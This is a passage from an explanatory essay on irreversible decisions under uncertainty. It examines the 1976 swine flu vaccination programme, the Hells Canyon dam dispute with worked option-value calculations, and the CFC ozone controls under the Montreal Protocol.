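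Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers against lawsuits, and the companies would not bottle the vaccine until Congress made the government liable for most claims. The first deliveries slipped from July to October, mostly because of this dispute, according to *The Swine Flu Program* (Ahart, 1977), testimony on behalf of Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO). Even then there was only enough vaccine for about 12% of the population. Trials in the spring had shown that a single dose did not work well in children, so the programme began with adults.

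Vaccination started on 1 October and stopped on 16 December. By then more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, twice as many as in any previous influenza season. Neustadt and Fineberg report that only one human case of swine influenza that autumn could not be traced directly to pigs. It was in Missouri, and no outbreak followed.

In late November doctors began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal form of paralysis, in recently vaccinated people. In early data, the risk of the syndrome was about 1 in 105,000 for vaccinated people, eleven times the risk for others, and their risk of dying from it was 1 in 2 million. For 40 million vaccinated people, these rates imply about 380 cases and 20 deaths. Some of those people would have developed the syndrome anyway, so the vaccine itself would account for about 350 cases, an excess risk of roughly 1 in 115,000. GAO's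 *Processing of Claims Resulting From the Swine Flu Program* (1981) reports almost 4,000 claims and 1,000 lawsuits for injuries of all kinds.

Sencer and Millar point out that a risk this small would hardly have mattered if the virus had been spreading. But after ten months with no sign of the virus, the risk was enough to end the programme.

### Would stored vaccine have come in time?

If no pandemic came, most of the money spent on making vaccine could not be recovered, but unused vaccine harms nobody, and the CDC thought it would keep for at least three years in cold storage. Injections, however, are irreversible. This difference favours making the vaccine at once and delaying the injections, provided that the injections could still come in time.

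By June, Sabin had joined Alexander in arguing for storage. No outbreak had appeared, even in the southern hemisphere, where the influenza season was approaching its peak. Sabin wanted to train volunteers in every area who could vaccinate their neighbours within a day or two of an alarm. The CDC responded with a short study, which Neustadt and Fineberg reprint, estimating that storage would cost $240,000 a year and that the whole plan would add $7–8 million if the programme started a year late. The CDC accepted that money was not the obstacle but rejected storage because vaccinating people would take too long.

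The study used the two most recent pandemics to estimate how quickly the virus might spread:

| Weeks after the first isolation of the virus in the US | 1957 | 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| First civilian outbreak | 3 | 7 |
| Outbreaks in at least a third of states | 10 | 12 |
| Peak of the epidemic | 14 | 15 |

The schedule allowed two to four weeks to hire and train staff, and about seven weeks to vaccinate 160 million people with 4,000 jet injectors, guns that force vaccine through the skin. The last people would be vaccinated 9 to 11 weeks after the order to start and protected two weeks later. The CDC wanted everyone protected before a third of the states had outbreaks, and storing the vaccine did not meet that goal.

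But this standard was very demanding. By the CDC's own figures, even the last people vaccinated would have been protected one to four weeks before the peak, and the average person by about week 8 or 9. The plan also kept early vaccination for elderly and chronically ill people, who are usually the most likely to die of influenza, and would have stored only the vaccine for everyone else.

The more serious problem is that clinics may not have been able to work that fast. The CDC's schedule required about 23 million injections a week. In mid-November, the busiest period for which Neustadt and Fineberg give a figure, the programme actually gave 6.4 million a week. At that rate, vaccinating 160 million people would take 25 weeks. The study also left out the time needed to confirm an outbreak.

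But frightened people might have turned up much faster than people who saw no danger. Alexander expected Seattle could vaccinate everyone quickly if the virus hit Denver, because the public would cooperate. One state health commissioner claimed that six weeks would have been enough for the whole state. Neustadt and Fineberg add that the CDC assumed clinics would close on Sundays and did not consider training emergency staff in advance, as the Army does with reservists. Nobody tested any of this, so it is uncertain whether storing the vaccine would have worked. Sabin's volunteers might have improved its chances, much as early work on a spacecraft would have made it safer to wait for better observations of 2024 YR4.

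### How late the vaccine could afford to be

A rough calculation shows how much depended on the probability of a pandemic. It counts only deaths and assumes a pandemic as severe as the one in 1957, which killed more than 60,000 Americans. If vaccinating everyone prevented 70% of those deaths, it would save 42,000 lives. At 1 death per 2 million vaccinations, vaccinating 200 million people would kill about 100.

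If the only choices had been to vaccinate now or never, the action threshold would have been 100/42,000, or about 0.24%. The advisers' lowest estimate, 2%, was about eight times that. At 2%, the programme's expected net benefit was about 740 lives saved, at roughly $180,000 each. This is about half the cost per expected life saved by the 1976 evacuation on Guadeloupe, using the lower estimate of the danger there. The low probability of a pandemic therefore did not make vaccination unreasonable.

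Storing the vaccine is a stronger alternative to immediate vaccination than doing nothing. It avoids the 100 deaths if no pandemic comes, but if one does, some people get the vaccine too late and some of the 42,000 lives are lost. If the chance of a pandemic is 10%, the formula for waiting from the first section makes storage the worse choice once delay loses more than 2% of the vaccine's benefit.

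The chance of a pandemic also fell between March and October. Suppose that, if a pandemic were coming that winter, there was a 90% chance of a warning somewhere by October. Out of 100 situations like the one in March, with a 10% chance of a pandemic, ten would lead to one. Nine of those would have given a warning by October, leaving one pandemic among the 91 situations without a warning, or about 1.1%. The table repeats this calculation for the full range of the advisers' estimates.

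| Chance of a pandemic in March | Most that delay could lose | Chance in October, with no new outbreak | Most that delay could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 2.4% | 10% |
| 10% | 2% | 1.1% | 21% |
| 2% | 12% | 0.2% | No limit: below the action threshold |

A loss of only 1% or 2% seems too optimistic, because some states would have had outbreaks before a late campaign finished. A loss of 10% to 20% seems possible if the campaign had kept to the CDC's schedule, but at the speed of the real programme it would have been much larger. By October, storage was clearly right for someone whose initial estimate was 2%, but it was a close call for someone who started at 10% or 20%, because it depended on how fast clinics could work.

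These figures are only illustrative, and the 90% is a guess. A pandemic as deadly as that of 1918 would have cut the limits to about an eighth. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the damage to public trust and the roughly 1,700 cases of paralysis that there would have been among 200 million people, and it uses a risk of death that nobody knew until the programme was over. If the vaccine had been ten times as dangerous, the action threshold would have been 2.4%, above the advisers' lowest estimate. Trials on a few thousand people could not have ruled this out, because a vaccine that dangerous would still have killed only 1 person in 200,000. Alexander's caution about vaccinating 200 million people was therefore reasonable, even though nobody had yet linked the vaccine to any serious illness.

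### Setting review points in advance

The GAO concluded that when officials must decide on very limited scientific evidence, they should schedule formal re-evaluations of the programme at key points. Sencer replied that officials had re-evaluated it three times, in June after the first trials, in July during the insurance dispute, and in December. Neustadt and Fineberg think only the December review might count. They think a review also needs a written list of the assumptions behind the decision, the deadline for each part of the decision, and an answer to Alexander's question about what evidence would change the plan. Ford had announced the programme without conditions, so officials had nothing specific to check it against.

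The June meeting shows how hard it is to reconsider a plan without such a list. The advisers had just learned that one dose would not protect children, who had been the main spreaders of influenza in earlier pandemics, and had heard Sabin's case for storing the vaccine. Stallones found Alexander's argument impressive but was persuaded by the CDC and by state officials, who said their plans had gone too far to change. A large majority voted to continue.

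Officials could have scheduled a review for September, after the southern hemisphere's winter, and another for the day the first vaccine arrived. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest tying the start of mass vaccination to an automatic trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size. A trigger would also have met one possible objection to deciding in two steps, that a cost-cutting budget office or a president seeking election might block the second. New York City's health officials, who doubted the forecast, did something similar on their own initiative. They drew up plans, took the federal money and waited for the virus to reappear before taking serious action. Britain vaccinated high-risk groups and kept a small stockpile.

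### A bad outcome or a bad decision?

Sencer and Millar defend the programme, arguing that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. They compare its direct cost, which they put at $137 million, with the enormous cost of a pandemic. In *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* (2006), Kilbourne also defends the demand for immediate vaccination as the best use of the science available in an unprecedented situation. But Sencer and Millar concede that the decision to start injecting people because of Fort Dix alone deserves "serious question and debate".

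A fair judgement of the officials has to rest on what they knew when they made each choice. As with the evacuation on Guadeloupe, the decision was not necessarily wrong because the feared disaster never came. The paralysis cases do not prove a mistake either, since officials learned of them only after vaccinating tens of millions of people.

By that standard, ordering the vaccine in March was a good decision, since the deadline was real and the main risk was wasting money. Starting to inject healthy adults in October is harder to judge, because it depends on how likely a pandemic still seemed and how quickly clinics could have responded to a new outbreak. The clearest mistake was committing in March to inject everyone. Officials knew they would have no vaccine for months and would learn more in the meantime, and Alexander had asked what they would do with that information. They could have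 ordered vaccine, trained staff and prepared clinics without promising to inject everyone. That promise would have been a mistake even if the pandemic had arrived that winter, because it did not make the vaccine available any sooner.

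## Damming Hells Canyon: when building cannot be undone

Officials in 1976 took an irreversible step, injecting a vaccine, to protect people. In other disputes, the feared harm would come from the irreversible step itself. From 1958 to 1975, Americans argued over whether to build another hydroelectric dam in Hells Canyon, the deepest gorge in North America, on the Snake River between Oregon and Idaho. Acting meant building the dam and permanently losing the wild river, while waiting meant leaving the river alone for the time being, with the option to dam it later.

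### The fight over High Mountain Sheep

In 1958 the Pacific Northwest Power Company, a joint venture of four private utilities, applied to build a dam at High Mountain Sheep, just upstream of the mouth of the Salmon River. The Washington Public Power Supply System applied to build a rival dam nearby, and only one could go ahead. Both sites were downstream of three earlier projects in the canyon (Banzhaf 2016, *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics*).

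The Federal Power Commission, which licensed dams, had to make the decision. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Udall v. Federal Power Commission* (1967), the Interior Department asked the Commission in November 1960 to postpone both projects. The department argued that other sources would meet the region's power needs for some years, and that engineers could use the time to find out whether salmon could get past such dams. In 1962 the department suggested that the federal government build the High Mountain Sheep dam, though the department saw no need for the power before about 1972. The Commission instead licensed the private companies in 1964.

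The Commission knew the dam would threaten the salmon. Adult fish swimming upstream could climb fish ladders, but young fish heading for the sea had to go through the turbines, which killed many of them. In August the deep water of the reservoir would hold less than three parts per million of oxygen, and salmon need about five. The Commission admitted that "real damage may and probably will be done" to the salmon runs, and said it could hope for the best.

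Stewart Udall, the interior secretary, took the Commission to court. In June 1967 the Supreme Court ruled for Udall by six votes to two. Justice William Douglas wrote that the Commission had assumed "that this project must be built and that it must be built now". The Commission had never established that building at once would serve the public better than building later or not at all. The Court sent the case back to the Commission to answer that question, and did not say whether anyone should build a dam.

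Justice John Harlan dissented, pointing out that the Commission had studied more than 14,000 pages of testimony and exhibits, and that only the Court seemed to think the site might need no dam. His point may be a good objection to the Court's use of its powers, but it also helps explain the gap in the evidence. The applicants were competing to build, and by 1967 the Interior Department wanted to build too, so none of them had much reason to argue for waiting.

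### What the canyon had to be worth

John Krutilla, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, testified when the case returned to the Commission. About a decade earlier, in *Hells Canyon Case*, he and Eckstein had thought conventional cost-benefit methods were good enough for the canyon, because most of what a dam provides has a market price. By 1969 Krutilla was concerned with the loss of the canyon, which those methods usually left out.

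*The Economics of Environmental Preservation* (Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti, 1972) sets out the full analysis, which relies on two trends. The first is that a hydroelectric dam's benefit shrinks over time, because the benefit is the money the dam saves compared with the next cheapest source of electricity, and technology makes the other sources cheaper. The second is that demand for wild places grows as population and incomes rise, while no technology can produce another Hells Canyon.

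Some of what the canyon offered, such as rare material for scientific research, had no measurable price. Fisher and colleagues therefore calculated how much the canyon would need to be worth in its first year to match the dam over the long run. With their central assumptions, including a discount rate of 9%, the dam's net benefits had a present value of $13.8 million. To match this, the canyon had to provide benefits of only $80,122 in the first year. They estimated that it would actually provide about $895,000:

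| Activity | Visitor days in the first year | Value per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing | 84,000 | $5 | $420,000 |
| Hunting big game | 7,000 | $25 | $175,000 |
| Hunting birds | 1,000 | $10 | $10,000 |
| Better hunting for other hunters | 29,000 | $10 | $290,000 |

A traditional analysis would have compared the $895,000 with the dam's average benefit of $2.9 million a year and favored building the dam.

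The required figure is so low because Fisher and colleagues expected rapid growth. They assumed that demand for visits would at first grow by 10% a year, until the canyon reached capacity after 20 years, and that the value of each visit would rise by 5% a year. On these assumptions, each dollar of benefit in the first year implies total benefits with a present value of $172. Without any growth, the total would be about $11. The canyon would then have needed to provide about $1.24 million a year, and the dam would have been the better choice.

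The conclusion therefore depends on growth, but steady growth of about 2.5% a year, slower than they assumed, would have been enough to favour preserving the canyon. Across all combinations of growth and discount rates in their published results, the required first-year benefit was between about $40,000 and $147,000. If other sources of electricity had stopped getting cheaper, the dam's net value would have roughly doubled, and the required benefit would have risen to about $160,000. All of these figures are far below $895,000. To defend the dam, someone would have had to show that demand for wild places would hardly grow, or that a day's fishing in the canyon was worth much less than $5.

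Irreversibility matters here even though the analysis treats the future as known. If people could have removed the dam and restored the canyon at no cost, they could have collected the dam's early profits and then removed it once the canyon became more valuable. Fisher and colleagues concluded that a developer facing these trends should build "immediately, if at all", because the dam would become a worse investment every year. Their conclusion would be the same if nobody expected to learn more about the canyon, because the analysis assigns no value to learning.

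### A law is easier to reverse than a dam

Congress ended the dispute on 31 December 1975 with the *Hells Canyon National Recreation Area Act* (1975), which protects 71 miles of the Snake between Hells Canyon Dam and the border of Oregon and Washington. The same law, *Public Law 94-199* (1975), cancelled the planned Asotin Dam. Its ban on licences for new dams in the area is now in the U.S. Code, under *Federal power and water resources projects*. Tens of thousands of people visit each year to hunt, fish and ride jet boats, according to *Hells Canyon Is Preserved as a National Recreation Area* (Powell, 2023).

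A later Congress could repeal the ban, so the decision not to build is not final. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, use Yellowstone National Park to explain how a decision to develop differs. If the country badly needed energy, legislators could open the park's hot springs to power companies. But if the companies had already drawn off the hot water, the geysers would eventually stop, and no law could restart them.

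Demolishing a dam does not restore the valley behind it. Reservoirs collect sediment, and their waterlogged banks can collapse when the water level falls, as happened at Brownlee Reservoir in the upper part of Hells Canyon. Plants and animals would return to a different landscape. Protecting the canyon by law is therefore much closer to waiting than to a permanent choice. The main loss is the electricity the dam would have produced in the meantime.

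### Building now or later

The 1972 analysis treated the canyon's future value as if it were known. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry, in a paper of the same year, asked how uncertainty changes the decision. Both found that a standard analysis can favour building too strongly when people will learn more later but cannot undo what they build.

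Their model has two periods, now and later. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, writes x₁ = 1 for building now and x₁ = 0 for preserving the canyon now. The later choice, x₂, works the same way, but building cannot be undone, so if x₁ = 1, then x₂ = 1. The canyon's later value depends on an unknown θ, which people learn between the two periods. Total benefits are u₁(x₁) now plus u₂(x₁, x₂, θ) later, with later benefits discounted to present value.

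Suppose that building now yields 1 in the first period and 6 later, while building later yields only the 6. The preserved canyon yields nothing now. Later it will prove to be worth either 0 or 10, with equal chance. There are four plans to compare:

| Plan | Traeger's symbol | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | Vⁿ(1) | 1 + 6 = 7 |
| Never build | Vⁿ(0) | ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5 |
| Postpone, then decide without learning θ | Vᵖ(0) | the larger of 5 and 6 = 6 |
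| Postpone, learn θ, then decide | Vˡ(0) | ½ × 6 + ½ × 10 = 8 |

Under the last plan, the government builds later if the canyon turns out to be worth 0 and preserves it if worth 10.

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares building now with never building. The difference is the project's net present value, 7 − 5 = 2, and since this is positive, the government should build. But postponing and learning is worth 8, which is more than either. The ordinary analysis misses two benefits of postponing:

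- Quasi-option value is the gain from learning, given that nobody has built yet: Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0) = 8 − 6 = 2.
- Simple option value is the gain from being able to build later, even without learning anything: Vᵖ(0) − Vⁿ(0) = 6 − 5 = 1.

The correct rule is to build now only if the net present value exceeds the sum of these two. Here the sum is 3, so the government should wait.

The example also shows the irreversibility effect, the claim that the prospect of learning should make people less willing to take irreversible steps. If nobody will learn anything, building now is better than postponing, 7 to 6. If people will learn the canyon's value, postponing is better, 8 to 7.

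Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, use a notation that makes it easier to see where the gain comes from. They write B₂(0, θ) for the later benefits of a preserved canyon and B₂(1, θ) for those of a dam. Quasi-option value is then

E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]},

where E means the expected value. The first term is the average result of choosing the better option after learning θ, and the second is the result of choosing the option that looks better on average. The difference can never be negative, because someone who has learned θ can always ignore it and make the choice they would have made anyway.

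### How far the case for waiting reaches

The example used a 50% chance that the canyon would prove valuable, but waiting is still the better choice at much smaller chances. If the chance is q, postponing and learning is worth 6(1 − q) + 10q, or 6 + 4q. This is more than 7, the value of building at once, whenever q is above 25%. The ordinary analysis favours preserving the canyon only when 10q is more than 7, or q is above 70%. Between 25% and 70%, it therefore favours building at once even though waiting would be better.

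The information also has to be accurate. Suppose the canyon is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10, and a study will report which, with the same chance of being right in either case. Waiting for the study is better than building now only if the study is right more than 80% of the time. If it is right 60% of the time or less, it has no value because it cannot change the later decision.

Waiting also forgoes more benefit when people need the dam's power soon. In the original example, the early benefit is 1, but building at once would be best if it were above 2. The Commission and the Interior Department were in effect arguing about the size of this benefit. The Commission expected the region to need the power by 1970–71, and the department expected no need until at least 1972–73. If the department was right, a dam built in the 1960s would have had little or no early benefit.

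If the government could remove the dam and fully restore the canyon at no cost, it could build now, collect the early benefit of 1, learn the canyon's value, and then keep the dam or restore the canyon, whichever was worth more. That plan is worth 9, compared with 8 for postponing. Waiting becomes the better plan only if restoration costs more than 2.

### The Dixit-Pindyck option value

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck defined a different option value in a 1994 book about business investment. They compared the chance to invest with a financial option, which gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price but no duty to do so. Their option value is the most a decision-maker can get when postponing is allowed, minus the most they can get when the choice is now or never. In the example, this is

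max(7, 8) − max(7, 5) = 8 − 7 = 1.

Quasi-option value is 2 because it is the difference between the value of postponing with learning and the value of postponing without it. The Dixit-Pindyck value is lower because it also subtracts what the government gives up by not building now. If the early benefit of building were 3 instead of 1, building now would be worth 9 and the government should not wait. The Dixit-Pindyck value would then be zero, but quasi-option value would still be 2, since learning would still help a government that had postponed.

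Traeger shows that the two values are equal only in special cases, whereas Fisher (1997) argued in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that they are equivalent. One special case is when both the net present value and the simple option value are zero.

The difference matters because each value has its own decision rule. A decision-maker should wait if the Dixit-Pindyck value is above zero and otherwise use the ordinary analysis. An analyst who instead treated that value as an extra cost of building would compare a net present value of 2 with an option value of 1, and wrongly recommend the dam. The analyst should count quasi-option value as a cost of building, but only together with the simple option value. In this example, quasi-option value alone equals the net present value, so leaving out the simple option value would make the choice look like a tie.

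Waiting is better in this example because its average payoff is higher, even with no adjustment for risk. It is also the riskier plan, since it yields either 6 or 10, while building now yields 7 whatever the canyon is worth. A government that disliked risk enough would therefore build the dam now.

Economists had already used "option value" for the extra amount that people would pay to be sure of having something available in the future. That amount does depend on attitudes to risk, and it can be negative. Arrow and Fisher added "quasi" to distinguish their concept from this one.

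### When building teaches more than waiting

The model assumes that people will learn the same amount whether or not anyone builds. If they can learn more by building a little than by waiting, the result can reverse. In *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Saphores and Carr trace the term for this, "dependent learning", to a 1987 paper by Fisher and Hanemann.

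Suppose the region in the example already has too much electricity, so building now brings an early loss of 1 instead of a gain of 1. The Interior Department warned that immediate construction would create such a surplus and cause large losses for the federal power system. Building now is then worth 5 and postponing without learning is worth 6, so a government that expects to learn nothing should postpone.

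Now suppose that the government could learn the canyon's value by building a tenth of the project but not by waiting, and that costs and benefits are proportional to the amount built. The early loss is 0.1. The tenth already built yields 0.6 later. The government can then choose the better use for the other nine-tenths, which is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 on average. The total is 7.7, compared with 6 for postponing. In this case, the prospect of learning is a reason for the government to take an irreversible step it would otherwise have avoided.

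Fisher and Krutilla also mention that people might build something partly to find out whether its effects are irreversible. But they think dependent learning, in which building provides the information, is unlikely to matter much for wild places. The value of an undiscovered plant, for example, becomes known through research, which is possible only if the plant's habitat survives.

Their view seems right for Hells Canyon. One of the main unknowns was whether salmon could survive another high dam, and biologists could study this at existing dams. By 1964, government researchers had found that only about 10% to 55% of young salmon made it out of one reservoir, depending on the year. Building High Mountain Sheep would have added little to this evidence, and nobody could have built a small part of it as a test. Waiting was useful only because researchers were studying the question in the meantime.

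The original result also assumes that the developer must build everything or nothing. Hanemann showed that when a developer can build any amount, the prospect of learning more does not always reduce the best amount to build now. It does if the land consists of separate areas and the value of each doesn't depend on what happens to the others. This assumption is doubtful for a river, because a dam affects the fish everywhere upstream. Economists later found more general conditions under which learning favours caution, and these matter most for greenhouse gas emissions.

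### Few people have estimated quasi-option value

Quasi-option value has influenced theory, but analysts have rarely estimated it for a real decision. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, found only a handful of studies that had. One of them, on forests in Costa Rica, concluded that uncertainty justified conserving more forest, but that quasi-option value mattered much less than the forests' benefits to the rest of the world and their rising value as they became scarcer. Similarly, rising demand was enough to justify preserving Hells Canyon.

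Other researchers have used surveys. In a small one, 158 people said what they would pay for cleaner water at Clear Lake, Iowa. The results implied that committing to the improvement at once, instead of waiting a year to learn more about it, had a cost equal to more than 75% of the average amount people would pay. Because the commitment was to pay for an environmental improvement, the value of waiting counted against acting to improve the environment. In a survey about a wetland in Sardinia, people who knew that scientists might learn more about it were willing to pay extra for cautious plans.

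Fisher and Hanemann worked through the example of a wild relative of corn that botanists discovered in the mountains of western Mexico. Unlike ordinary corn, it grows back every year, so a successful hybrid could save farmers the cost of replanting. Fisher and Hanemann assumed a 25% chance that preserving the plant's habitat would bring any benefit. The expected future benefits were $0.76 billion for preserving the land and $3.11 billion for developing it, yet quasi-option value was $328 million. They chose several of the most important inputs for illustration, so the result illustrates the method and is not a reliable estimate of the land's value.

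There is also a good reason why estimates are rare. The economist Myrick Freeman and colleagues, quoted in the OECD chapter, point out that anyone who can calculate quasi-option value has already compared postponing with building now, and so knows which is better. In the example, the figures of 7 and 8 are enough to make the decision, and splitting the advantage of waiting into its parts only explains it. The Commission needed to include postponement among the options it compared in 1964, but it did not need an estimate of quasi-option value.

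## CFCs and the ozone layer: acting on models that kept changing

The calculations for Hells Canyon assumed that people could list the values the canyon might turn out to have. In the dispute over chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a family of industrial gases, no model predicted the most damaging outcome, the collapse of ozone over Antarctica every spring. Scientists discovered the collapse after ten years in which the predicted harm rose and fell as they refined their models. Releasing CFCs was an intervention in an atmosphere that nobody fully understood, and the protective action was to stop making them.

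### How CFCs destroy ozone, and why the damage lasts

Most of the world's ozone, a form of oxygen, is in the stratosphere, about 10 to 50 km up. It absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause more skin cancer and eye damage. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans because the gases are stable and non-toxic. The same stability keeps CFCs intact until rising air carries them above about 24 km, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom removes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule. That oxygen atom then bonds with a loose oxygen atom, which leaves the chlorine free to react with another ozone molecule.

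Douglass, Newman and Solomon (2014), in *The Antarctic ozone hole*, explain that only about 1% of the atmosphere's air rises high enough each year for much of its CFC content to break down. The two most common CFCs therefore have average lifetimes of 52 years (CFC-11) and 102 years (CFC-12). If all emissions stopped, 38% of the CFC-11 and 61% of the CFC-12 would still be in the air 50 years later.

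Because the gases last so long, a delay in stopping emissions postpones recovery by more than the delay itself. Suppose the amount of a gas in the air grows by 3% a year until emissions stop, and then declines according to its lifetime, T years. Each year of delay leaves about 3% more gas to remove, and removing it takes a further 0.03 × T years. For each year of delay, recovery therefore comes later by

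1 + 0.03T years.

That is about 2.6 years for CFC-11 and 4.1 years for CFC-12.

### Ten years of changing predictions

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would deplete the ozone layer. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) describes what followed. Molina and Rowland told reporters that a 10% loss of ozone could cause as many as 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States, and called for a ban on CFCs in products such as hairspray and deodorant. The aerosol industry attacked them, and one trade magazine suggested they were Soviet agents. But some companies switched to other propellants and advertised the change. Almost every American company had followed by 1978, when federal agencies banned non-essential uses of CFCs in food, drug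 and cosmetic products. Canada, Sweden and the Netherlands also passed bans, but most of Europe did not.

In 1977, without waiting for proof of harm, the US Congress authorised the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and endanger public health.

The predictions then changed repeatedly. In 1976, the US National Academy of Sciences published an estimate of how much ozone would eventually be lost. It raised the estimate sharply in 1979, then lowered it in 1982 and again in 1984. According to Douglass and colleagues, the 1982 report suggested a loss of 5–9% over 100 years if CFC use continued on its 1977 course.

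A government that followed only the latest estimate would have tightened its controls after 1979 and relaxed them after 1982. In 1984 it would probably have decided to wait, because the predicted loss was shrinking and lay mostly in the distant future, and nobody had shown that the ozone layer was thinning over the places where most people live. Even so, if skin cancer rises in proportion to lost ozone, Molina and Rowland's figure implies that a loss of 5–9% would cause 40,000 to 72,000 extra cases a year in the United States alone.

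The formula for waiting in the first section would also have favoured delay. It depends on d, the chance that the harm arrives before the information does, and in 1984 d looked close to zero because the models predicted slow ozone losses. But the estimate of d came from the same models as the estimate of the harm's size, so if they were wrong about the chemistry, they could also be wrong about how much time was left.

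The ozone estimates changed because scientists were still working out which reactions mattered and how fast they went, whereas the impact probability for 2024 YR4 changed as astronomers steadily narrowed down one orbit using physics they trusted. When an estimate has moved a long way several times because the underlying science is unsettled, the next revision could easily be as large, in either direction. A government could have used the size of past revisions as a rough minimum for the model error in the current estimate, and planned for ozone loss well above or below that estimate.

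### What the models had left out

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels over Antarctica had dropped by about 30%. Other accounts put the loss at about 40% compared with the 1960s. The models had predicted a gradual loss at an altitude of about 40 km. The observed loss was much larger, happened only in spring, and was in the lower stratosphere, where no study had predicted that chlorine would have much effect.

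The evidence had existed for several years. Andersen and colleagues report that Antarctic stations measured a drop in ozone of about 20% in 1981, but none of them published it or checked with the others. Japanese scientists published the first report of the seasonal loss in 1984 without realising its importance. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the ozone treaty, told a Senate committee that the British group hesitated to publish because its results seemed too fantastic (*The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, 2005). He also said that programmers had set satellite computers to reject readings far below the range the models predicted. If so, scientists were using the models to discard data that would have shown the models were wrong.

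The models were missing chemical reactions that happen on the surfaces of cloud particles. Scientists had assumed that most chlorine in the stratosphere was locked up in two compounds that do not attack ozone, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. That is true in most places, but the Antarctic winter is different:

1. Strong winds circle the continent and keep out warmer air. At 20 km, the temperature stays below −80 °C from mid-May to mid-October, cold enough for clouds to form even in the very dry stratosphere.
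2. On the cloud particles, the two harmless compounds react and release chlorine gas.
3. When sunlight returns in late August, it splits the chlorine gas into single atoms, which attack ozone.
4. The reaction already in the models needs loose oxygen atoms, which are scarce there. Instead, pairs of chlorine monoxide molecules join up, and weak sunlight splits them and frees the chlorine again.

By early October this process destroys nearly all the ozone between about 16 and 20 km. Explorers had reported the clouds around 1900, but nobody had understood their role in the chemistry.

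More years of measuring ozone would have given little warning. Benedick says that chlorine over Antarctica more than tripled, from a natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to 2, before ozone showed any effect. Until then, ozone measurements were little help in judging how close the damage was. A government waiting for a clear loss of ozone would have seen one only after chlorine had passed the threshold.

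By 1988 the concentration had reached 3 parts per billion. If emissions had stopped completely that year and natural sources had kept supplying 0.6, the level would have taken about 28 years to fall back to the threshold of 2 if the rest had all come from CFC-11, and about 55 years if it had all come from CFC-12.

### Negotiating from contradictory models

Formal negotiations began in late 1986. Most scientists still regarded the Antarctic ozone losses as an anomaly that might have a natural cause, so they did not settle the argument. Benedick recalls that the models gave "varying, sometimes contradictory predictions each time they were refined". The models predicted no global loss for at least twenty years if emissions stayed at existing levels. Thirty years of measurements showed no statistically meaningful loss at middle latitudes, and the few measurements of ultraviolet light at the ground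 showed a decrease.

The European Community was the main opponent of controls, and Benedick says its position relied heavily on claims from a few chemical companies. American producers and users of CFCs accepted the idea of international controls in September 1986. Late in the talks, some officials in the Reagan administration tried to weaken the American position and suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses, but Reagan personally decided in favour of strong controls.

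Benedick told the American delegation never to exaggerate the science, even where it was ambiguous. The case for a treaty needed only three claims, which the contradictory models did not undermine: chlorine from CFCs can destroy ozone, CFCs stay in the air for decades, and serious damage was possible. It did not need a reliable forecast of how much ozone the world would lose. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs and halons, related gases that contain bromine and were used mainly in fire extinguishers.

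Results from a large Antarctic expedition, released about two weeks later, showed high levels of chlorine and the worst seasonal ozone loss so far. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had also decreased by small but significant amounts over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere between 1969 and 1986. The models behind the treaty had been too optimistic about both Antarctica and the rest of the world.

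### A treaty built to be revised

The controls agreed in 1987 would not have been enough. By 1988, studies indicated that stabilising chlorine and bromine at existing levels would make the Antarctic ozone losses permanent. But the negotiators had expected to learn more and had designed the treaty so that it could be changed. Independent expert panels regularly assess the science, technology and costs, and governments then revise the controls.

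The parties to the Montreal Protocol can revise its controls by adjustment, which speeds up the phase-out of substances already covered, or by amendment, which adds new ones. Andersen and colleagues count six adjustments and five amendments between 1990 and 2016. Benedick says the list of controlled chemicals grew from 8 to more than 90. Ford's swine flu vaccination programme had no such procedures for revision.

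A treaty of this kind let governments start with limited cuts in 1987 and strengthen or weaken them later, rather than choose between full controls and none.

Revision works only if someone measures what is happening, and the treaty still has gaps. It exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) explains that negotiators had assumed only 0.5% of production would escape, and concludes that industrial emissions are now delaying the ozone layer's recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that feedstock emissions and space debris together could delay recovery by up to a decade. In November 2026 the treaty's members discussed adding monitoring stations in poorly covered regions but could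 not agree on the arrangements, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty.

### The world without the treaty

In a 2009 study described by NASA Earth Observatory, Newman and colleagues simulated what would have happened if nobody had ever regulated CFCs. Their model combined atmospheric chemistry with winds, temperature and sunlight, so ozone loss could change the climate of the stratosphere, which could then affect the ozone. They let emissions grow by 3% a year and ran the model from 1975 to 2065.

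| Simulated year | Result |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 17% of the world's ozone has gone, and a hole forms every year over the Arctic as well as the Antarctic |
| 2040 | Ozone is below 220 Dobson units, the level that defines the ozone hole, across the whole world |
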